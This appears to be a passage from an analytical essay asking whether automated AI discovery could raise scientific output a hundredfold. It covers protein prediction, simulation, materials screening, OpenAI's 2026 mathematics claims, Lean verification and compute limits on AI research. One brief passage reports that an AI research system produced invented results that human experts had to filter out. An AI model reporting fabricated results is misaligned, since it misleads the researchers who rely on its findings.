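A researcher can also use these numbers to decide when quick, unreliable tests are worth running. If a test is wrong 30 per cent of the time, she needs about eight times as many of them as of perfect tests, so she gains only if she can run them more than eight times as fast.

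How many tests an automatic discoverer could save depends on how many tests people use now. Finding the right one of a million hypotheses takes about 20 error-free yes-or-no tests if each is chosen ideally, so ideal choices would cut the number threefold if people now use 60 such tests, and 300-fold if they use 6,000. Nobody has counted this for science as a whole, but the predictability of experiments gives some idea. A yes-or-no test is most informative when both answers are equally likely. For better choices to cut the number of tests a hundredfold, today's tests would have to be so predictable that the less likely answer came up only about once in 1,200 times.

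Screening random chemicals for a new drug can be that predictable, because nearly all of them do nothing. Late drug trials are much harder to predict. About 58 per cent of Phase 3 trials succeed, so finding out whether the drug worked already provides about 98 per cent of the most information a yes-or-no result can give.

Research seldom gets close to the theoretical minimum, partly because the true hypothesis may not be among those being considered. Nobody had thought of general relativity in 1859, so astronomers could rule out the explanations they had, but no sequence of tests could have picked out the right one. An automatic discoverer should be good at thinking of new explanations, but it might not know it needed one until an experiment contradicted all those it had.

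The ideal test may also be impossible to carry out. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes a strategy of always choosing the question that splits the remaining probability in half. If the unknown is a number between one and a million, the first question can be whether it is above 500,000. But if the unknown is which of a million chemicals kills a bacterium, the ideal first test would be to mix half of them in one dish, where they would react with each other and each would be too dilute to work. Testing them one at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average, unless the laboratory has some idea which ones are likely to work.

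Prior knowledge therefore saves the most work when each test rules out few candidates. If theory or old data shortens the list of candidates from a million to a thousand, a laboratory that can halve the list with every test saves half its work, or 10 tests out of 20, while one that has to test candidates individually saves 99.9 per cent.

### Predicting protein shapes from old experiments

AlphaFold has done this for the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding a single shape in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026). Pushmeet Kohli leads the science programme at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold.

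AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. The first version led the field's regular prediction contest in 2018 but was too inaccurate to be useful to scientists. In 2020 the second version came close to the accuracy of experiments for many proteins. The contest was a fair test because entrants had to predict shapes that laboratories had found but not yet made public. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Kohli says over three million scientists have used them.

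All this depended on an enormous amount of laboratory work. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures that scientists had placed in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, since 1971. Even at $100,000 each, those structures would have cost $17 billion. AlphaFold also compared each protein with related ones among hundreds of millions of known sequences, most of which came from cheap DNA sequencing.

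Laboratories still work out protein structures by experiment, even though AlphaFold can predict them. The archive released roughly 14,000 new structures in 2020 and about 15,000 in 2024. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, associated the use of AlphaFold with an increase of more than 40 per cent in the new experimental structures that researchers submitted. Part of the increase may have come about because a good prediction makes raw experimental data easier to interpret, but the most active researchers may also have been the quickest to adopt AlphaFold.

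Scientists still do these experiments partly because the predictions contain errors. In *Nature Methods*, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's most confident predictions with experimental data. The errors were about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and about one in ten of these predictions was too inaccurate for detailed work such as drug design. Anandkumar says the predictions get worse for proteins unlike those in the training data. Kohli's open questions include how proteins change shape and what they do, and the archive has much less information about either.

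Biologists now have a great many predicted protein shapes, but the rest of biology has not sped up to the same degree. Knowing a protein's shape helps a drug company design a molecule that binds to it, though the company still has to find out whether blocking that protein helps patients.

### Simulating instead of testing

AlphaFold learned from past experiments, but a simulation can start from the laws of physics. For instance, scientists know the equations for the flow of air and water. To solve them, a computer usually divides space into a fine grid and calculates the flow at every point in small time steps.

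Anandkumar's team developed a shortcut called a neural operator in 2020, according to Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems*. Engineers train it on many solved examples, each pairing a starting state with a later one. It then predicts the later state from a new starting state without going through all the small steps. An ordinary neural network works with a fixed grid of points, but a neural operator represents a continuous function, such as the temperature everywhere in a room, so it can make predictions on a finer grid than the one in its training examples.

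Anandkumar says the gain over conventional methods is 10,000 to a million times in many areas. Her team's weather model, FourCastNet, learned from about 50,000 samples drawn from some 40 years of weather records. She says it is tens of thousands of times faster than traditional models and about as accurate. These figures come from the method's inventor, but the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now publishes AI forecasts alongside its own, so others can compare the two. She says FourCastNet predicted two hurricanes several days before traditional models did, though she warns that a few successes prove little.

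However, these are gains over other simulations. A faster simulation reduces the number of experiments only if researchers trust it enough to skip them.

Anandkumar's clearest example of skipped experiments is a medical catheter. Bacteria can swim up the tube into a patient's body, so her colleagues used a neural operator to design obstacles inside the tube to stop them. The new shape cut contamination about a hundredfold and needed only one set of physical experiments. Anandkumar does not estimate how many sets trial and error would have taken, so we can't tell how many experiments the simulation avoided. The problem suited simulation because physicists know the equations for the fluid and biologists had already measured how the bacteria swim.

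Simulation has also reduced the number of experiments needed in fusion research. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a program in a simulator to control the magnets that hold plasma, an extremely hot electrically charged gas, inside a reactor. The program then worked on the real machine. Other groups use neural operators, a type of neural network, to predict how plasma will behave, so that the people running the reactor get a warning before the plasma becomes unstable.

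These models are much less reliable outside the conditions they learned from. Pedram Hassanzadeh's group at the University of Chicago tested this by retraining FourCastNet on weather records that excluded every tropical storm stronger than Category 2. When they gave it the early stages of Category 5 storms, it predicted storms that were far too weak. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, it could still forecast strong storms there, because it had learned from similar ones elsewhere.

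This problem is harder in fusion. A fusion power station would need a plasma that stays hot from its own fusion reactions. No magnetic reactor has produced one yet, so researchers have no measurements for checking their models of such a plasma.

Even when scientists know the exact laws, they may be unable to solve the equations. Quantum mechanics describes the electrons in every molecule, but Anandkumar notes that an exact solution for about 100 electrons would take longer than the age of the universe with current methods. Chemists use approximations, which work well for some properties and badly for others. In an August 2026 interview with Latent Space, a technology publication, Anandkumar said that the usual design for language models would not work for industrial simulations, because it would have to process hundreds of billions of data points at once, more than all the world's computers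 could handle.

Her solution is better mathematics, and this may be the strongest argument that simulation could improve suddenly. An automatic scientist could invent new approximations by thought alone and check them against existing measurements within days. But some problems may have no approximation that is both fast and accurate enough.

### More crystals than anyone can make

AI predictions can also give laboratories more to test. DeepMind's GNoME predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable crystals. According to Kohli, it learned from about 48,000 stable materials, 20,000 of them known from experiments and the rest from calculations. GNoME proposed 2.2 million new crystals and predicted that 380,000 would be stable enough to be useful. DeepMind estimated that this was equivalent to 800 years of progress.

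When DeepMind published the results in 2023, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the 380,000 stable crystals, or about one in 500. A-Lab would need about 300 years to attempt them all at the pace of its 17-day run.

But 300 copies of A-Lab could attempt them all in one year, which the world could afford if the crystals were valuable enough. The size of the backlog is therefore weak evidence for the forecast. A more serious difficulty is that making a crystal does not show whether it is useful. A new battery material, for instance, has to survive thousands of charges. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Anandkumar also cites experiments in which many of the materials did not work as predicted.

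Such predictions save experiments if they separate good candidates from bad ones well enough. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 candidates, and one in 1,000 has the property it wants. Screening them by simulation removes 10 per cent of the good candidates and 99 per cent of the bad ones, leaving 90 good and 999 bad. About one test in 12 then succeeds instead of one in 1,000, which is 83 times as many successes per test.

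The simulation produces this 83-fold gain even though most of the candidates it approves are bad, so a simulation can be very useful without being very accurate. But the gain falls to 4.5-fold if the candidates are unlike its training data and it approves 20 per cent of the bad ones.

### New findings from old papers

Some discoveries need no new measurement because the evidence is already in print. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while others described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation problem that makes fingers cold and numb. The two groups almost never cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. Nobody knows how many such connections remain, but an automatic discoverer could read every paper and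 look for them.

Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents launched in 2025, already searches the literature for new hypotheses. Kohli reports promising laboratory tests of these hypotheses but does not say what share succeeded. In the best-known case, researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. After about a decade of work, the researchers had concluded that the DNA takes tails from different viruses, but they had not yet published this. Within two days, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first among five.

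This was less than ten years of work in two days, because an earlier paper by the same group already contained an important part of the answer. The ten years also included the experiments, without which nobody would have known that the first explanation on the list was right.

Gary Peltz at Stanford used the co-scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He used liver tissue grown from human cells to test three types of drug that it suggested and two that he chose himself. Two of the co-scientist's three suggestions reduced the scarring, and neither of his did. Five drugs are too few to show that the AI chooses better than an expert.

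A search for antibiotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives larger numbers. The researchers tested 2,335 chemicals on the bacterium *E. coli*, and about 5 per cent stopped it from growing. They trained a program on these results, used it to rank about 6,000 other compounds, and tested the top 99. Just over half worked, roughly ten times the original success rate, although the two collections were not strictly comparable. One of the successes was an abandoned diabetes drug, which they named halicin. The computer search took only hours, Kohli notes, but years later halicin is still not an approved medicine.

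Old data can sometimes validate a finding as well as suggest one. A researcher can set aside part of the records, form a theory from the rest and see whether it predicts the part set aside. Scientists in Yudkowsky's story do this by giving bright students one-eighth of a picture and checking the students' theories against the remainder.

If an AI tested a million useless ideas on the same records, about 50,000 would pass by luck, because each would have a 5 per cent chance of passing an ordinary test. Geneticists face the same problem when they compare about a million DNA variants with each disease. They accept a link only if luck would produce one that strong less than once in 20 million tries. By the formula used to set the size of drug trials, this stricter standard requires only about five times as many people as an ordinary test. In fields with large enough records, an automatic discoverer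 could therefore check an enormous number of ideas without new experiments. Many of the results would be correlations, however, and somebody would still need to find out what caused them.

Searching old records may be the most likely way for output to jump in fields that depend on experiments, because an automatic discoverer could start on every accessible archive immediately. But the supply of old data is limited. To raise total output a hundredfold for just one year, the archives would have to contain about as many undiscovered findings as science now produces in a century. Physicists who reanalysed collider data gained at most the equivalent of a few times more data, but they had already studied those records carefully, so less thoroughly studied archives might yield more.

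AI may also learn to get more from small amounts of data. Forethought expects AI to invent learning methods that need no more examples than people do, and perhaps fewer. Its argument mainly concerns AI research and ordinary jobs, where people can already show what good work looks like. Such methods would help scientists with little data, but they could not reveal a fact if the data contained no evidence of it.

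### When thinking can replace testing

Amodei expects the value of extra intelligence to vary between tasks and fields. How much it reduces the number of experiments needed depends mostly on whether scientists can solve the relevant equations and how well they have measured the system.

| | Well-measured system | Poorly measured system |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists know the laws and can solve them | Catheter design: simulate, then run one set of tests | A new type of reactor: simulate, then check each important prediction |
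| Scientists do not know the laws or cannot solve them | Protein shapes: predict from past experiments | Ageing or dark matter: make new measurements first |

Dark matter is an extreme case. Astronomers infer that it exists from its gravity, but many theories of what it is fit their observations. An automatic scientist could propose more theories and reject some that conflict with old data. If the remaining theories predict the same results for everything measured so far, only a new measurement can distinguish them.

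Much of medicine is closer to dark matter research than to catheter design, because nobody can write down equations for everything a drug does in the body, and medical records leave out most of what happens there. Kohli thinks future AI may simulate entire cells, which would help, but researchers would first need detailed measurements of cells to build and check the simulation.

Researchers can speed up some of those measurements. Scientists took about half a century to collect the 170,000 protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. Ten robot laboratories, each testing 120 chemicals a day on cells, could collect as many results in about five months. An AI could then learn to predict which chemicals harm cells, and later projects could skip many of those tests. But a record of how drugs affect people after ten years of use would take at least ten years to collect, unless somebody had already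 kept one.

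## Fields that need no laboratory: mathematics and machine learning

If physical experiments are the main limit on research, output should jump first in fields that don't need them. A mathematician tests a claim by trying to prove it, and a machine-learning researcher tests a new method by running a program. AI systems can already do much of the intellectual work in both fields, which makes these fields the closest available test of the forecast. Brand, whose records end in about 2025, found no clear acceleration in mathematics, but that changed within a few months in 2026.

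### Mathematics in 2026

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed on 1 August. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that in September the company claimed a model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within the year.

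OpenAI chose what to announce and when, so these numbers do not give a growth rate. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tries to fix this by choosing the problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician and not the economist of the same surname, keeps a catalogue of the problems Erdős posed. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he picked 68 that seemed especially hard and interesting and whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

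Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of AI models on 68 mathematics problems. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write a proof that a computer could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Further attempts with Astra and larger budgets raised the total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

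The October release came from a newer, unreleased model. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, so the 372 groups of results represent a success rate of 9 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by the company's own count, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that if a person had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics.

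| Status of the October release | Manuscripts |
|---|---|
| Released on 6 October | 722 |
| Withdrawn on 7 October | 3 |
| Corrected in the first days | 14 |
| Main result has a computer-checked proof | 300 |
| Main result has no complete computer-checked proof | 419 |

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one of the three had a sign error and the other two relied on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* describes the corrections, which concerned proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) attributes the count of 300 to OpenAI, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the share was still about 42 per cent in late November. The share is lower when counted by problem,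 because several manuscripts can concern the same one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) found such proofs for only 127 of the 372 problems.

Independent confirmation has been much slower. By early October the mathematical community had confirmed none of the most famous claims, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and reviews of major results usually take months or years. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, though some proofs may contain serious errors. Even if half of the 419 manuscripts without a complete computer-checked proof were wrong, more than 500 of the 722 would stand.

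### For whom this is a hundredfold

The 722 manuscripts are an enormous output for one author but few compared with what the whole field produces. The comparison below uses round figures and assumes that a productive mathematician writes three papers a year.

| Compared with | Papers a year | The 722 manuscripts are |
|---|---|---|
| One productive mathematician | 3 | 240 times as many |
| A department of 50 such mathematicians | 150 | 5 times as many |
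| New mathematics papers on arXiv | About 50,000 | 1.4 per cent |
| All mathematics publications | More than 100,000 | Under 1 per cent |

To raise the field's paper count a hundredfold, AI systems would have to write about 10 million papers a year, equivalent to 38 releases of this size every day. The money for that may exist. OpenAI says the average result took as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, 38 releases a day would cost between $5.5 billion and $55 billion a year, at most 2 per cent of what the world spends on research. But the releases would also use up about 55 million open problems a year, which people or AI systems would have to think of.

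The number of papers is a poor guide to progress, and the number of old problems solved is a better one. Suppose that, without AI, mathematicians would have solved half of Bloom's 68 problems over the next 30 years. They would then have solved about 1.6 in the first year. Solving seventeen in three months is an annual rate of 68, about 43 times as fast.

The 30 years are a guess, and the pace could not last on this list, which would be empty within a year. Still, a 43-fold rise in a few months is a jump, although it falls short of a hundredfold. Outside experts have checked only some of the results, but they are good evidence for people who expected fast change in fields that don't have to wait for a laboratory.

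### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. The author states the claim precisely and then writes a proof in which every step must follow from a definition, a basic assumption or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number n is even if there is a number a such that n = a + a. Given n = a + a and m = b + b, the proof has to name a number c such that n + m = c + c. It names c = a + b, which leaves one equation to check:

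(a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b)

This follows from the rules for reordering a sum, so the kernel accepts the proof whether a professor or a language model wrote it. An AI system can therefore make thousands of attempts without a person reading any of them, and a false step wastes only a little computing time.

A Lean proof guarantees only the statement as typed. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the author forgot "greater than 2", a program could disprove the statement at once with the number 2, but the result would have no bearing on the conjecture. Other slips are harder to spot. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula that accidentally allows division by zero may not mean what its author intended.

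Adamczewski and Bloom therefore settled the Lean statements beforehand, and Bloom reviewed those that an AI had translated. A separate program then checks that the submitted proof has exactly the same statement, that it adds no assumptions and that the kernel accepts every step. OpenAI's 300 proofs have had less scrutiny. In October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

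Translating a proof into Lean can also take far more work than finding it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines. The paper cited a deep earlier theorem that the translators had to prove from the beginning, because Lean's library did not include it. For this reason, Epoch AI's test probably understates how many problems a model could solve on paper. Translation should take less work as the library grows, because each theorem needs to be translated only once.

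A Lean proof and a written proof of the same result can both be correct but use different arguments. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and included Lean code. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues later showed that the code does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

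### Checking, reading and choosing problems

People still have to check whatever Lean has not verified. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished problems, 30 referees reviewed 39 proofs, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, the 419 manuscripts without complete Lean proofs would need about 840 to 1,260 referee reports. First Proof's problems had short solutions, while many of OpenAI's papers are over 100 pages long.

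The delay is longest for the largest claims. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. OpenAI has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. The work involves no apparatus, but the claim still has to wait for validation, as a drug does.

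An automatic discoverer could presumably shorten this wait by translating its own proofs into Lean. OpenAI said the Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours to find and 17 hours to translate and verify. If that ratio held for other problems, checking would take only about a sixth of the total time. Human refereeing is a bottleneck in 2026, but it may not remain one.

Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop, according to Infobae. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of its author who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies risked closing lines of inquiry without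 producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

Whether this limits research output depends on who needs to understand the results. A validated theorem counts as a finding even if nobody enjoys reading it, and a later AI system can use it. But if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, output measured that way may have risen very little.

The supply of good problems could matter more for a long period of fast growth. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. His example also suggests that the model may be succeeding because it can try techniques from every field on every problem. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August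 contained earlier ideas without proper credit.

If most of the solutions combine existing techniques in new ways, 2026 may prove to be a one-time surge. Problems that had been within reach for decades would be solved in a year or two, and the rest would have to wait for new ideas. The model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it received, which is consistent with this, but OpenAI has not said which ones, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were the deeper problems. However, new theorems lead to new questions, and some mathematicians suspect that the model already sets problems for itself, because a few of the solved ones were so specialised. An automatic discoverer would by definition choose its own questions, though it is unclear whether people would care about millions of them.

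### When the experiment is a computation

Machine learning has no proof checker. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher trains a model with it and measures the result. A common estimate of the computing this takes is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. Training a small model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 83 hours. Training a model with a hundred times as many parameters on a hundred times as many tokens takes 10,000 times as much computing, but 10,000 chips could in principle finish it in the same 83 hours.

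Chips therefore do the job of laboratory benches. More benches only let more experiments run at once, but more chips can often make each experiment finish sooner too. A researcher can also rent chips within minutes.

*DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that reads earlier papers and its own past results, then proposes new methods. A language model scores each idea for usefulness, quality and how much testing it would reveal. The system then picks ideas by a rule much like the one in self-driving laboratories, with a bonus for unexplored ideas. A coding agent writes and runs the experiment, and if the new method beats the best existing one, other agents run further tests and write a paper.

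DeepScientist produced about 5,000 ideas, tested roughly 1,100 of them and had 21 successes. Each success took an average of 52 tests and about 950 hours of chip time. The system raised accuracy in finding which agent in a group caused a failure from 16.7 to 47.5 per cent, but the gain in making language models run faster was only 1.9 per cent. It also made three successive improvements in two weeks to the detection of text written by AI, which Weng and colleagues compare to three years of human research.

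These are the developers' own figures, and three human experts checked the outputs and filtered out invented results. Weng and colleagues chose tasks where each test took about 18 hours of chip time on average. They conclude that ideas are now plentiful and filtering and testing them have become the bottleneck.

Their most important result for the forecast is that the number of valuable findings rose almost in proportion to computing power. The project ran on 16 chips. If the relation held up to 1,600 chips, they would produce a hundred times as many findings, and the two million hours of chip time would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. For one narrow subject with cheap tests, a hundredfold jump might require only more money. There is reason to doubt that the relation would hold over such a range, because with the eight linked water tanks, eight times the equipment made learning only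 1.7 times as fast. Good ideas for three tasks could also run out.

The whole field could not do the same, because everyone would be bidding for the same chips. Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about five and a half years, which is far faster than the number of laboratories has ever grown but too slow to count as sudden.

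Better results on a benchmark are also easier to get than good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, and it did about as well.

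Two cases are a small sample, and authors may judge a rival version of their own work harshly. But this is an outside judgment, unlike the DeepScientist figures. It suggests that current systems do well when a number defines success and worse when someone has to decide what is worth finding out. An automatic discoverer would not have that weakness, so the study is better evidence of how near such a system is than of what it could do.

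### Whether more researchers can replace computing power

Suppose an AI company suddenly had a million excellent researchers and no more chips. How much faster its research would go depends on θ, the measure of how badly a fast task makes up for a slow one in Jones's model. If thinking and computing have equal weight and thinking becomes infinitely fast, the ceiling for any θ below zero is:

ceiling = 2^(1/|θ|)

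On a fixed stock of chips, the maximum speed-up is twofold if θ is −1 and 32-fold if θ is −0.2. A hundredfold speed-up would require θ to be above about −0.15.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A company that can easily use one in place of the other should shift its budget towards the cheaper one, so the size of the shift indicates θ.

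They got two opposite answers. In the basic version of their model, researchers and computing power substitute easily for each other, which would allow a very large speed-up. The other version accounts for the growing size of the best models, which means that a full-size experiment takes more computing every year. In that version, extra researchers barely make up for missing chips. Neither answer is secure, because the data cover only four companies, and the choice between them depends mostly on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

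Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in 2025 that they often can. The best models have grown so much faster than the stock of chips that companies can run fewer and fewer full-size experiments, yet their software has kept improving at about the same rate. He also expects cleverer researchers to learn more from each small run. This is a fair point against a very low θ, but it doesn't show that θ is near zero. Companies also hired many more people and bought many more chips then, and either could have kept progress going.

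### The speed-up inside AI companies

AI companies are the obvious place to look for a jump, because they get the best models first and have more chips than any university. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and it used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work.

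Yet the company has found no sustained doubling of the pace of its research. The two findings are compatible. If 26 per cent of the work took no time at all and the rest went on as before, Amdahl's Law would give a speed-up of 1.35 times. Doubling the pace would need a share of at least 50 per cent, and a hundredfold speed-up would need 99 per cent. Claude also takes some time over the work it leads, and a person may have to redo part of it. The share has grown quickly and could pass 50 per cent soon, so the lack of a doubling in 2026 is weak evidence about the pace in 2028.

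Machine learning has a further route to a jump, because its product can do machine-learning research. The growth equation of Bloom, Jones and colleagues gives a simple way to think about this feedback. In their equation, growth in technology A depends on research effort S and on β, which measures how quickly progress gets harder. If AI does the research, effort rises as AI improves. In the simplest case S is proportional to A, and then:

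growth rate of A = constant × A^(1−β)

If β is below 1, each improvement speeds up the next one. With the value for computer chips, 0.2, a tenfold improvement in A would make growth 6.3 times as fast. If β is above 1, each improvement slows the next one. With the value for the whole American economy (3.1 in the published version of their paper, 2020), a tenfold improvement would slow growth by a factor of about 126. Nobody has a firm value of β for AI software.

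The equation also treats researchers and chips as one kind of effort. A better model immediately supplies more and better thinking, but chips still have to be manufactured. If computing power is a strong bottleneck, S lags behind A and the feedback is weaker than the equation implies. AI research could then speed up severalfold before slowing to the pace at which factories deliver chips.

### What carries over to laboratory science

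Mathematics jumped in 2026 and laboratory science did not, as the second premise would lead us to expect. But AI may be further ahead in mathematics because it is better at mathematics, since developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a program can check. They have no such program for experiments on mice, so biology might be slow even if its experiments were quick. The comparison therefore supports the premise without settling it. An automatic discoverer would be equally good at both fields, so its arrival would let us tell the two explanations apart.

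Machine learning shows that the premise is too narrow as worded. The field needs no laboratory, but its tests run on chips that factories have to produce, and its research has not sped up in the way that mathematics has. The potential speedup depends on how much of the existing equipment each test uses. A proof takes a few hours on one of millions of chips, while a full-size training run can occupy a large part of a company's chips for months.

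Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect this kind of uneven acceleration, with fields whose results a computer can check moving ahead of the others. They work at Google DeepMind, which has an incentive to be optimistic about AI in science. They think the cost of a new hypothesis is approaching zero, but the cost of testing it will stay the same without major investment in laboratories.

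Advances in mathematics could help laboratories by improving simulation, but only after several further steps. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief that the time needed to solve certain puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* explains that if the disproof is right, faster methods may exist for many calculations, including some in biology. Researchers would still need a method fast enough to use, and biologists would then have to compare its predictions with real cells.

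Faster progress in AI would speed up experimental fields only if it let scientists manage with fewer experiments. Drug development has had decades of better computers and chemistry software, yet Tomašev and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years.

They also point out that better AI could make it harder to recruit for some trials, if it designs treatments for ever narrower groups of patients. A drug for one patient in a hundred might work far better for those patients, so the trial could be smaller, but finding enough of them could take longer than recruiting does now.

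Nor could a jump confined to mathematics lift the total very far. Mathematics accounts for roughly 3 per cent of the three million or so research papers the world publishes each year. If its output rose a hundredfold and every other field stayed the same, total output would be about four times as large:

0.97 + 0.03 × 100 = 3.97

If fields that need no laboratory made up 10 per cent of research and output in the other 90 per cent did not change, a hundredfold rise in those fields would make total output about 11 times as large. For total output to rise a hundredfold, output in those fields would have to rise about 990-fold.
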